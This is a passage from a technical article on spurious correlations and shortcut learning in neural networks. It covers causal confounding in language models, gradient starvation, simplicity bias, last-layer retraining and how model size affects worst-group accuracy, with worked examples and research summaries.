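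In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues checked the formula against official vaccination counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Estimates from a more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed close to the official figures, which fell within the panel's confidence intervals in 10 of 11 waves. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar pattern in India, with average errors of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with 2,700.

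Meng's identity covers biased samples, but it assumes that the recorded values are true, so it doesn't cover biased labels. It also concerns averages, which selection distorts more easily than it distorts a learned relationship. If selection depends only on a feature that the model observes, a model of the right form can still learn how the label depends on the features. If selection also depends on the label, as with the discarded negative reviews that Gardner and colleagues describe, the relationship in the dataset changes.

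### Can a model infer the hidden cause?

Much of the discussion under the causal confusion post is about whether a large network lacks the hidden variable. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment there, argues that a deep network can infer the variable, for instance as "something that is a confounder of shorts, sunscreen, and ice-cream". (OOD means out of distribution, and an x-risk is a threat to humanity's survival.) Another commenter suggests that a language model could learn to estimate whether a passage comes from Reddit, because some of its training documents reveal their source.

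This objection is strong when the model sees more than one record at a time. Suppose the context contains ten earlier days with shorts from the same unnamed place, and ice cream on four of them. That result is about 23 times as likely in the 38% place as in the 77% place. If the two kinds of place were equally common in training, the best prediction for the next day with shorts is about 40%, which is close to the correct 38% even without a column for the place. Extra clues about the weather also help. Sunscreen, sunglasses and crowded beaches each measure the sun with some noise, and combining many independent clues reduces $v$. But both methods require more information per example, which adding more records of the original kind doesn't provide.

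The post's reply to the commenter is that a model trained on static data can guess at hidden variables but can never know which guesses are right without labels for the source or data from interventions, in which someone sets a variable on purpose instead of just observing it. The ten days of context show that this is too strong as a claim about prediction, but it often holds as a claim about causes. "Shorts cause ice cream" and "the sun causes both" can produce exactly the same table of frequencies, so adding more rows can't show which is true. The commenter had cited Gregor Mendel as someone who discovered the hidden factors of inheritance without being able to manipulate them. The post's reply was that Mendel needed interventions to find them.

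Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested a version of this on small language models with 25.7 million parameters, trained on artificial worlds described in numbers. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden cause made two quantities negatively correlated, although raising the first raised the second. Each model saw four records from a world and then predicted what would happen if someone set the first quantity to a given value.

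| Records in the context | Right direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The top row is what the post's argument predicts, since observations alone didn't reveal the direction. The middle row is more surprising, because the model had evidence from interventions and still followed the observed correlation in 19 worlds. That model found the right direction in only 4 of 8 worlds when Xun doubled the number of interventions, but in 7 of 9 when Xun removed the observations instead. The counts are small, but they suggest that the model had learned how to use interventions and that the observations interfered.

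More training did not help the models trained only on observations. Raising the share of interventional samples from none to all made the predicted effects larger but didn't improve their direction. The run with only interventional samples did better on questions about interventions early in training but worse by the end. Xun also trained models with 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times as many. With mixed records, these models still reversed the effect in 31.8% of worlds, against 6% with interventions alone. The larger models also predicted weaker effects overall, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size itself. All of Xun's models are tiny, and none were trained on ordinary text.

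### Causal knowledge in text

The shorts example leaves out that a language model also learns from text about the world. Its training text includes explanations that correlation isn't causation, that the moon causes tides and that tiny organisms cause mould. It also includes the results of experiments, so the model gets evidence from interventions that people carried out. A commenter on the post notes that people learn most of their science this way, from books and papers rather than their own experiments. Another replies that babies experiment constantly, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. The first answers that such play teaches basic physics better than it teaches statistics, where people often draw spurious causal conclusions until they are trained not to.

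The post accepts that models will learn to imitate human talk about causality, and that this takes some causal reasoning. It questions whether models will apply that reasoning robustly, and whether a model that can state a causal fact also uses it in its other predictions. A model might correctly explain why wearing shorts doesn't cause ice cream sales and still rely on the correlation when it chooses an action.

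In *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs*, Hobbhahn et al. (2022) found that larger language models answered causal questions better, but that models did worse when the form of a question suggested a different answer than its content did. In a review of later work, Xun cites strong 2023 results from GPT models on everyday causal knowledge and near-chance 2024 results on inferring causes from statements about correlations. These results are consistent with models doing well mainly on questions whose answers someone has already written down.

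Text can also teach a strategy for finding causes. Xun's review cites Lampinen and colleagues (2023), whose agents learned from purely passive data how to experiment, and then did so when they had the chance. With natural-language explanations, the agents generalised correctly even when two features had been perfectly correlated throughout training. Regression has no unique answer in that case, so the explanations supplied information missing from the examples.

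*CausalGame* (2026) tests recent frontier models on games with hidden causal mechanisms, which the models mostly failed to identify. In one family of games, only two attempts, about 0.3% of the total, reached the best outcome. Both scored zero for causal reasoning, so the models had succeeded by trial and error. More computation for reasoning gave no consistent benefit, but a better software framework for running the models as agents raised survival by 6.9% on average. These results are evidence that training on text about causality isn't enough for models to identify a new mechanism. The paper doesn't compare models trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show how fast training is reducing these failures.

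### Does compression favour the true cause?

The most general objection to the post is the compression argument, which holds that a model that must account for a lot of data will replace shallow patterns with the real causes. A model that predicts its data well could also store the data in fewer bits. On this argument, the model discards explanations that compress the data poorly, and the true causal structure is always among those it keeps. Different causal confusions should also point in unrelated directions and cancel out as models grow.

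In the sunny place, recording whether the person bought ice cream takes an average of 0.778 bits a day if the model has no other information, and 0.733 bits if it is given the shorts. That saves 0.045 bits a day, or about 45,000 bits over a million days, while the rule itself takes perhaps a few dozen bits to write down. So as long as the weather stays hidden, keeping the spurious rule gives better compression, and the advantage grows with the dataset. If the model is also given the weather, the average falls to 0.537 bits and the shorts save nothing more, so the model can drop the rule without using any extra bits.

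The compression argument therefore works when the data reveal the true cause, either directly or through enough clues. In those cases, it also gives a reason to expect larger models to do better, since they can represent a more complicated cause. But if the same hidden variable affects a large part of the dataset, the errors it causes all point the same way, so they don't cancel out.

Yue and colleagues provide evidence from the favourable case. In their toy problem, a driving agent can see an obstacle and has to react to it while ignoring its own previous brake light, which is correlated with braking. A linear rule can solve the task, but a linear model didn't learn it through ordinary training. Deeper networks found the causal rule sooner. The video game models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, also scored better on causal reasoning as model size and data increased.

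### Can fine-tuning correct the rest?

After training a model on a static dataset, developers usually fine-tune it before deployment, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on feedback. One commenter asks why a model that has learned a spurious correlation couldn't make mistakes early in fine-tuning and then learn to correct them. Another points to the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds.

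The post treats this as the most important open question in its argument. It answers that fine-tuning on new data with the same kind of loss may replace old spurious correlations with new ones that fit the new data, so the model does well only until conditions change again. Training the model while it acts would be better, because its actions are interventions, but a sudden change could do serious damage before the next update.

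Much therefore depends on the fine-tuning data. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) fine-tuned language models on correct solutions to questions about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise, using simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Accuracy rose consistently with the number of questions, and gradually increasing the complexity of the worlds helped. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for imitation. Their method chooses interventions that show which features cause the expert's behaviour, either by acting in the environment or by asking the expert.

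This kind of correction may work only on data similar to the data used to make it. Xun found that the models had learned to predict positive effects by default, and retrained them on worlds where effects were randomly positive or negative. The bias disappeared on worlds like those in the new training set, but the models still favoured positive answers on an outside set of causal questions.

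## Why training picks up easy features first

A network can rely on a spurious feature even when its data contain everything needed to learn the core feature. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the network learns easy-to-compute features first. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn these features first and keep relying on them. How long their advantage lasts depends on the training settings and on the examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

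### A worked example

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the core feature equals the label. The spurious feature is +2 or −2, and its sign matches the label in 95% of examples. The spurious feature is easier to learn because its magnitude is larger.

Let $u$ be the core feature's contribution to the right answer and $v$ the spurious feature's. The total score for the right answer is $u+v$ on ordinary examples and $u-v$ on the exceptions. Starting from zero, each step of gradient descent on the logistic loss, with step size 1, changes the contributions by

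$$\Delta u = 0.95\,\sigma(-(u+v)) + 0.05\,\sigma(-(u-v))$$
$$\Delta v = 4\left[0.95\,\sigma(-(u+v)) - 0.05\,\sigma(-(u-v))\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each $\sigma$ term is the error that remains on a group of examples. It starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the model becomes confidently right. The factor of 4 is the square of the spurious feature's size.

| Steps taken | Core part $u$ | Spurious part $v$ | Next change in $u$ | Core part if the spurious feature is absent |
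|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.99 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.17 | 0.08 | 1.60 |
| 22 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 0.04 | 3.05 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

After one step, the model gets 95% of the examples right, mostly through the spurious feature. Little error remains on those examples, so the push to learn the core feature drops from 0.50 to 0.13. Without the spurious feature, it would have dropped only to 0.38. The model gets every exception wrong until step 22, when the core feature begins to outweigh the spurious one.

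The exceptions make this recovery possible. If the correlation were perfect, both contributions would grow from the same error, and $v$ would stay four times as large as $u$ no matter how long training ran. The model would then fail on every example where the correlation reverses.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for very wide networks. The spurious feature is learned faster at the start if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature must therefore be more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core one at 95% agreement, and more than twice as strong at 75%.

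### Gradient starvation

The drop in the gradient for the core feature is an example of gradient starvation, a term Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, modified so that light intensity revealed the label. The network classified new modified pictures perfectly but failed on unmodified ones. The training pictures still showed whiskers and body shapes, but the network hadn't learned to use them.

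Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a simplified model of a very wide network trained with a small weight penalty.

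One demonstration used a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not change this, nor did weight penalties, dropout, another optimiser or a different architecture.

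Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights, did work. It stops the strong feature from pushing the error close to zero by itself, so some error remains for the weaker feature to reduce. But starvation cannot be the only mechanism, because *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a linear example of shortcut learning that does not meet the conditions of the starvation theorem.

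### Two skews in easy tasks

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why training fails even on tasks that should be easy. In their tasks, the core feature completely determines the label, its distribution never changes, and a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes. The spurious feature takes two values and is independent of the core feature within each class. These constraints rule out noise and hidden causes as explanations for a failure. Linear classifiers can still fail under them, and the researchers traced those failures to two properties of the data, a geometric skew and a statistical skew.

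The geometric skew comes from how hard the examples are to separate. Training with logistic loss eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that separate the examples by a fixed margin. On handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that these weights have to grow as the number of examples grows, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard examples. A classifier can avoid the large weights by using the spurious feature for the majority of examples, where it matches the label, and the core feature only for the few exceptions.

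Let $\rho$ be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. With a spurious feature of ±1, their theorem bounds its weight by

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

If $\rho = 0.04$, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any example that had the minimum margin of 1. If $\rho = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11.

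Longer training does not remove this skew, because training converges to the max-margin classifier. More data may not remove it either. If the required weights grew as a fixed power of the number of examples, $\rho$ would depend only on the share of exceptions, so a larger sample from the same source would not change it.

The statistical skew requires only that one group outnumber the other. To isolate it, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. For the photographs, this increased the training set from 50,000 images to 455,000. Duplication adds no new examples to separate, so the geometry stays the same. Even so, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature,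 on both digits and photographs.

Longer training does reduce this second kind of reliance, but extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious contribution, relative to the core contribution, shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the worked example, if the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of examples, the ratio after many steps is about

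$$\frac{v}{u} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;t\right)}$$

| Agreement $p$ | Ratio after 1,000 steps | Ratio after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Training for a thousand times as many steps cuts the ratio by a little more than half. The ratio falls because the core part keeps growing, while the spurious part $v$ settles at the numerator of the formula, which is 1.47 for $p = 95\%$. At 95% agreement, a spurious signal a little over four times as strong as any in training would flip the model's answers after 1,000 steps, and one about nine times as strong would flip them after a million.

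### The XOR proof

In these linear models, the spurious feature is easier only because it is larger or more frequent. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a core feature that is harder to compute. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, which is positive when they differ and negative when they match. Neither value alone carries any information about the label. The third value is spurious and disagrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining values are random.

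The proof covers a two-layer network with both layers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Every batch is new, so more steps also mean more data. The proof divides training into three stages.

1. In a very short opening stage, each unit's weight on the spurious value takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
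2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start with a disadvantage of about $\sqrt{d}$.
3. Once the network is confidently right on the majority, the error that would teach it XOR becomes exponentially small.

At the end of training, the network's accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to zero on the exceptions. By then, it has trained on about as much data as it would have needed to learn XOR without the spurious value. In one version of the theorem, it has trained on far more than that.

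The proof requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so exceptions must become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. The theorem gives no numerical threshold for a real dataset because "much smaller" isn't quantified. Only the third stage needs this condition, and the spurious feature also dominates early in training when exceptions remain common.

For a fixed $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit. The spurious weight grows until errors on the exceptions balance the gains on the majority. The XOR weight then grows at the rate

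$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes about 4.7 times as long to catch up when exceptions make up 1% of the data as when they make up 10%, and about 32 times as long when they make up 0.1%. In the simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, but it retained the spurious feature, with some units specialised in XOR and others in the spurious value.

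### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the same head start with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that a very wide network learns independently of one another, each at a speed set by a number called its eigenvalue. With squared-error loss, the unlearned part of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the slower pattern is still unlearned when only 1% of the faster one is.

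Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks on data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so when most examples share a shortcut, the network learns that shortcut first.

Large clusters also keep more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and one unit from the origin, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

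$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. A cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 when the variance is 1, and one with 2.5% gets 0.024, a ratio of 13 to 1. If the variance falls to 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The variance acts like the penalty in ridge regression. This formula describes the best linear fit to the whole distribution, so more steps do not change it, and more data from the same source only bring training closer to it.

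The same analysis suggests that strongly penalizing a network's outputs may not stop it from relying on a shortcut. As the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training gives, which can still depend on the shortcut. In experiments with a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this result supports the theory but does not show that it can independently predict which shortcut a network will learn.

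### Do more steps help?

More training steps help when exceptions keep producing errors and learning the core feature is the easiest way to reduce them. The four-point example and the XOR simulations with common exceptions both meet these conditions, as does a version of Colored-MNIST. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that a network trained on that version learned the colour quickly and that the digit became dominant only later. The rise in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds over repeated passes also fits this pattern, although memorisation may explain part of it.

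The core feature stays suppressed if the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut, if the exceptions are too rare to stop the shortcut from growing, or if the model can fit them separately with smaller weights than it would need to learn the core feature for all examples. Training loss can fall whether or not the core feature catches up.

Randomness in training can affect which features a network learns. Li and colleagues argue that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts, while the noise from small random batches favours core features. In their experiments, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, but adding random noise to the images increased it. Their theory assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two features, so it does not explain how a core feature emerges. The theory also seems to contradict the XOR proof, where SGD learns the shortcut. The difference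 may come from batch size, since the XOR proof requires very large batches, which make the gradient much less noisy.

### Larger steps and fewer examples

The size of each training step, which the learning rate sets, matters as well as the number of steps. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at different learning rates, usually until they classified every training example correctly. Networks trained at higher rates relied less on spurious features in artificial datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and across several architectures. On ImageNet, they relied less on backgrounds and textures. Changing other settings, such as batch size, momentum and weight penalties, did no better at producing networks that were both robust and easy to compress.

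In the proposed explanation, a network follows the shortcut early in training and gets the exceptions wrong. A high learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these wrong answers, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose 2.5% of examples are exceptions to the shortcut, as in one version of Colored-MNIST. If the network gives the right answer a score of +1 on ordinary examples and −1 on exceptions, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. If the scores grow to +5 and −5, they account for 95%. The next updates then mostly reduce errors on the exceptions, which weakens the shortcut. With a low learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

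Across datasets, accuracy on balanced test sets correlated strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from exceptions. This supports the explanation, but Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand the dynamics. Training also breaks down if the learning rate is too high. And the mechanism works only when the training data contains exceptions, because a shortcut that always holds never leads to a confident mistake in training.

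Removing data can also help. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* finds that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a few of the examples that contain the spurious feature. Its method removes small subsets of the data that include these examples, without anyone having to specify the spurious feature or the images that contain it. The method works even when the spurious signal is weaker than the core one, a case where the spurious signal is hard to detect in individual examples.

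This result makes it harder to predict reliance on a shortcut from the correlation alone, because two datasets with the same correlation could produce different amounts of reliance if one contains more of the influential examples. Gradient starvation may explain why some examples have more influence than others. An example that the network already classifies correctly from the core feature contributes little error, so it does little to teach the shortcut. A larger sample from the same source would add more influential examples, but also more of the other examples.

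### Core features that a network learns but does not use

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether a network that relies on a shortcut still represents the core feature. They used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked above a harder picture. The lower picture determined the label, and the upper digit was spuriously correlated with it. When that correlation was perfect in the training data, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the output of the final convolutional layer, using balanced examples. It could identify the lower picture with high accuracy when that picture was a digit or an item of clothing. When it was a car or truck, the classifier did well only if the network's training data had contained some exceptions to the correlation, though a 99% correlation left enough of them.

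They based a repair method, deep feature reweighting, on this finding.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Build a balanced set from held-out data by keeping every example of the smallest group and sampling equally many from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
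5. Repeat the fit on ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

The original 2022 results covered two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are correlated with the toxic label.

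| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because the shortcut helped on data with the original mix. Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for training the whole network to do well on its worst group, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four worst groups. Izmailov and colleagues later found that most of such methods' advantage comes from how they weight features. After last-layer retraining, none of the specialised methods they tested beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points.

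Retraining only the last layer cannot add a feature that the earlier layers don't extract. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with a stronger pretrained network. Their worst-group accuracy was only 50% on satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, where the groups were regions of the world and the test images were newer than the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the entire network on images without their usual textures raised it to 81.4%.

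Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated where in a network shortcuts reduce accuracy. They trained matching networks in parallel on clean and skewed data, varying which data they used for each block of layers. No single block explained the full loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly added spurious information, while later layers mostly lost core information. *SpurAudio* (2026), a test of sound classification from a few examples, also found that background sounds affected accuracy from the first layer onwards, with a larger effect at the end of the network. So shortcuts don't form only in the last layer, though it is often a convenient place to correct them.

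How well last-layer retraining works depends on the retraining data as well as the features. Earlier work had found that it helped even when the held-out data were imbalanced, which suggested that balanced data were unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the gain mainly to a better balance of groups. Some held-out sets were more balanced than the training data, and some methods gave more weight to exceptions to the spurious correlation without needing them labelled. When the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set, retraining did not improve on ordinary training.

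A balanced set can be hard to obtain when the correlation is strong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that very few usable examples may remain if data are also scarce. If 10 of 10,000 images are exceptions to the correlation, five in each of two classes, a balanced set contains five images from each of the four groups, or 20 in total. In a ResNet-50, the last layer fitted to those 20 images takes 2,048 features as input.

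## Whether larger models rely on spurious features more or less

Making a network larger can raise its worst-group error even as its average error falls. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training models of many sizes on the same pictures. The largest were over-parameterised, meaning they had more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly.

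Most of these experiments used a reweighted loss instead of plain ERM. It divides each example's loss by $\hat p_g$, the share of the training set that belongs to the example's group:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Reweighting the training examples makes all groups contribute equally. In the Waterbirds dataset, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The method only works if someone has identified the spurious feature and labelled the groups.

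For CelebA, where blond men make up 0.9% of the training pictures, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-10 networks and varied their width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they ran the pictures through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and then through 1 to 10,000 random units, and trained only the final weights. (This is the kind of random-features model that Bombari and Mondelli analysed for regression.)

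| Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks that fit every training image | 0% | rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random units | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

With the ordinary loss, worst-group error was high at every model size. It stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, while average error fell below 5% for the largest models. The larger models therefore lost the benefit of reweighting but did no worse than models trained with the ordinary loss.

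### Which solution memorises fewer examples

The large models seem to have memorised the exceptions, like the ERM network in the original Waterbirds experiment. Sagawa and colleagues propose that when many solutions fit all the training data, training tends towards the one that requires memorising the fewest examples.

Suppose that 90 of 100 training pictures are typical and 10 are exceptions, and that a model always identifies the background correctly but misidentifies the bird in 20% of pictures, perhaps because the bird is small or partly hidden. A rule based on the background gets the 10 exceptions wrong, while a rule based on the bird gets 20 pictures wrong, 18 typical ones and 2 exceptions.

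| Training | Cost of background rule | Cost of bird rule | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, ordinary loss | 10% error | 20% error | Background |
| Small model, reweighted loss | 50% error | 20% error | Bird |
| Large model, either loss | 10 pictures to memorise | 20 pictures to memorise | Background |
| Large model, 10 typical pictures and 10 exceptions | 10 pictures to memorise | 4 pictures to memorise | Bird |

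A small model can't memorise the training pictures it gets wrong, so they keep adding to its loss. Reweighting counts each exception, where the background doesn't match the bird, nine times as much as a typical picture. That is enough to give a small model a lower loss when it classifies by the bird than by the background. A large model can memorise its mistakes and bring the loss close to zero with either rule, so multiplying the loss on exceptions by nine changes very little. On new pictures, the background rule gets every exception wrong, while the bird rule gets 80% of them right.

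Ten times as many pictures from the same source would multiply both counts by ten, so the background rule would still have the lower count. The count is a simplification, since real models mix both features. It also fits CelebA less well, because women without blond hair make up 44% of the training set, so gender alone would predict hair color poorly.

To make the argument exact, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Training converges to the max-margin classifier whether or not the loss is reweighted. Each memorised example needs its own weight on the noise features, so the squared size of the weights grows with the number of examples memorised:

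$$\|w_{\text{spurious only}}\|^2 \le a + \frac{b\,n_{\text{exceptions}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core only}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise features. When exceptions are rare, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has smaller weights. If there are enough noise features and the spurious feature has very little noise, the theorem shows that this classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds. With no noise features and unlimited data, reweighted training brings worst-group error below one quarter. The proof assumes that typical examples outnumber exceptions by at least 2,000 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 in Waterbirds, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't predict an error rate for real pictures.

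Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 3,000 examples and a 9 to 1 ratio of majority to minority examples. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best.

One possible remedy, based on the last row of the table, is to discard typical pictures until the groups are equal in size. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network trained on all the data, and their average errors were nearly the same. With the groups balanced, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors than smaller ones.

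A strong penalty on large weights also helped large reweighted models by stopping them from fitting every training picture. With a strong enough penalty, larger models seemed to do better than small ones on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA. Whether training lets a model fit the exceptions one by one therefore matters more than how many parameters it has.

### Other evidence of memorisation

Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core one, leaving open the case where the core feature is accurate but requires larger weights. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied such a case. Their set-up was much like the simulation by Holstege and colleagues, in which models memorised exceptions through noise features. The model eventually shifted from the spurious feature to the core one without this noise, but when noise was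 present, memorisation removed the error that would have caused the shift. A theorem for linear classifiers gives the same two outcomes.

Bayat and colleagues also designed a training method that counteracts memorisation. It raises the loss on a training example when a network that has not trained on that example predicts it wrongly. Using no group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA.

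Other papers found signs of memorisation in trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a much larger gap between training and test accuracy for small groups than for large ones. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the most affected group in Waterbirds was about ten times as vulnerable to privacy attacks as the typical groups. Such attacks generally work best on examples that a network has memorised.

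In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed disturbance to the training pictures after training. The network's answers flipped far more often on exceptions than on typical pictures, as one would expect if it had fitted each exception separately. Kumar used the flips to find the exceptions and rebalance the training data, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels.

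### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger models did at least as well as smaller ones, and sometimes better, on the group where each model was least accurate. They trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) because developers often don't know the groups. They varied the depth and width of three kinds of image network (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and of BERT, a language model, starting some from pretrained weights and others from random ones.

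Pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, as they got larger. A ResNet-152's worst-group error on Waterbirds was about 18% lower than a ResNet-18's. On two CelebA tasks, size made almost no difference. Models trained from random weights didn't improve with size on any of the datasets.

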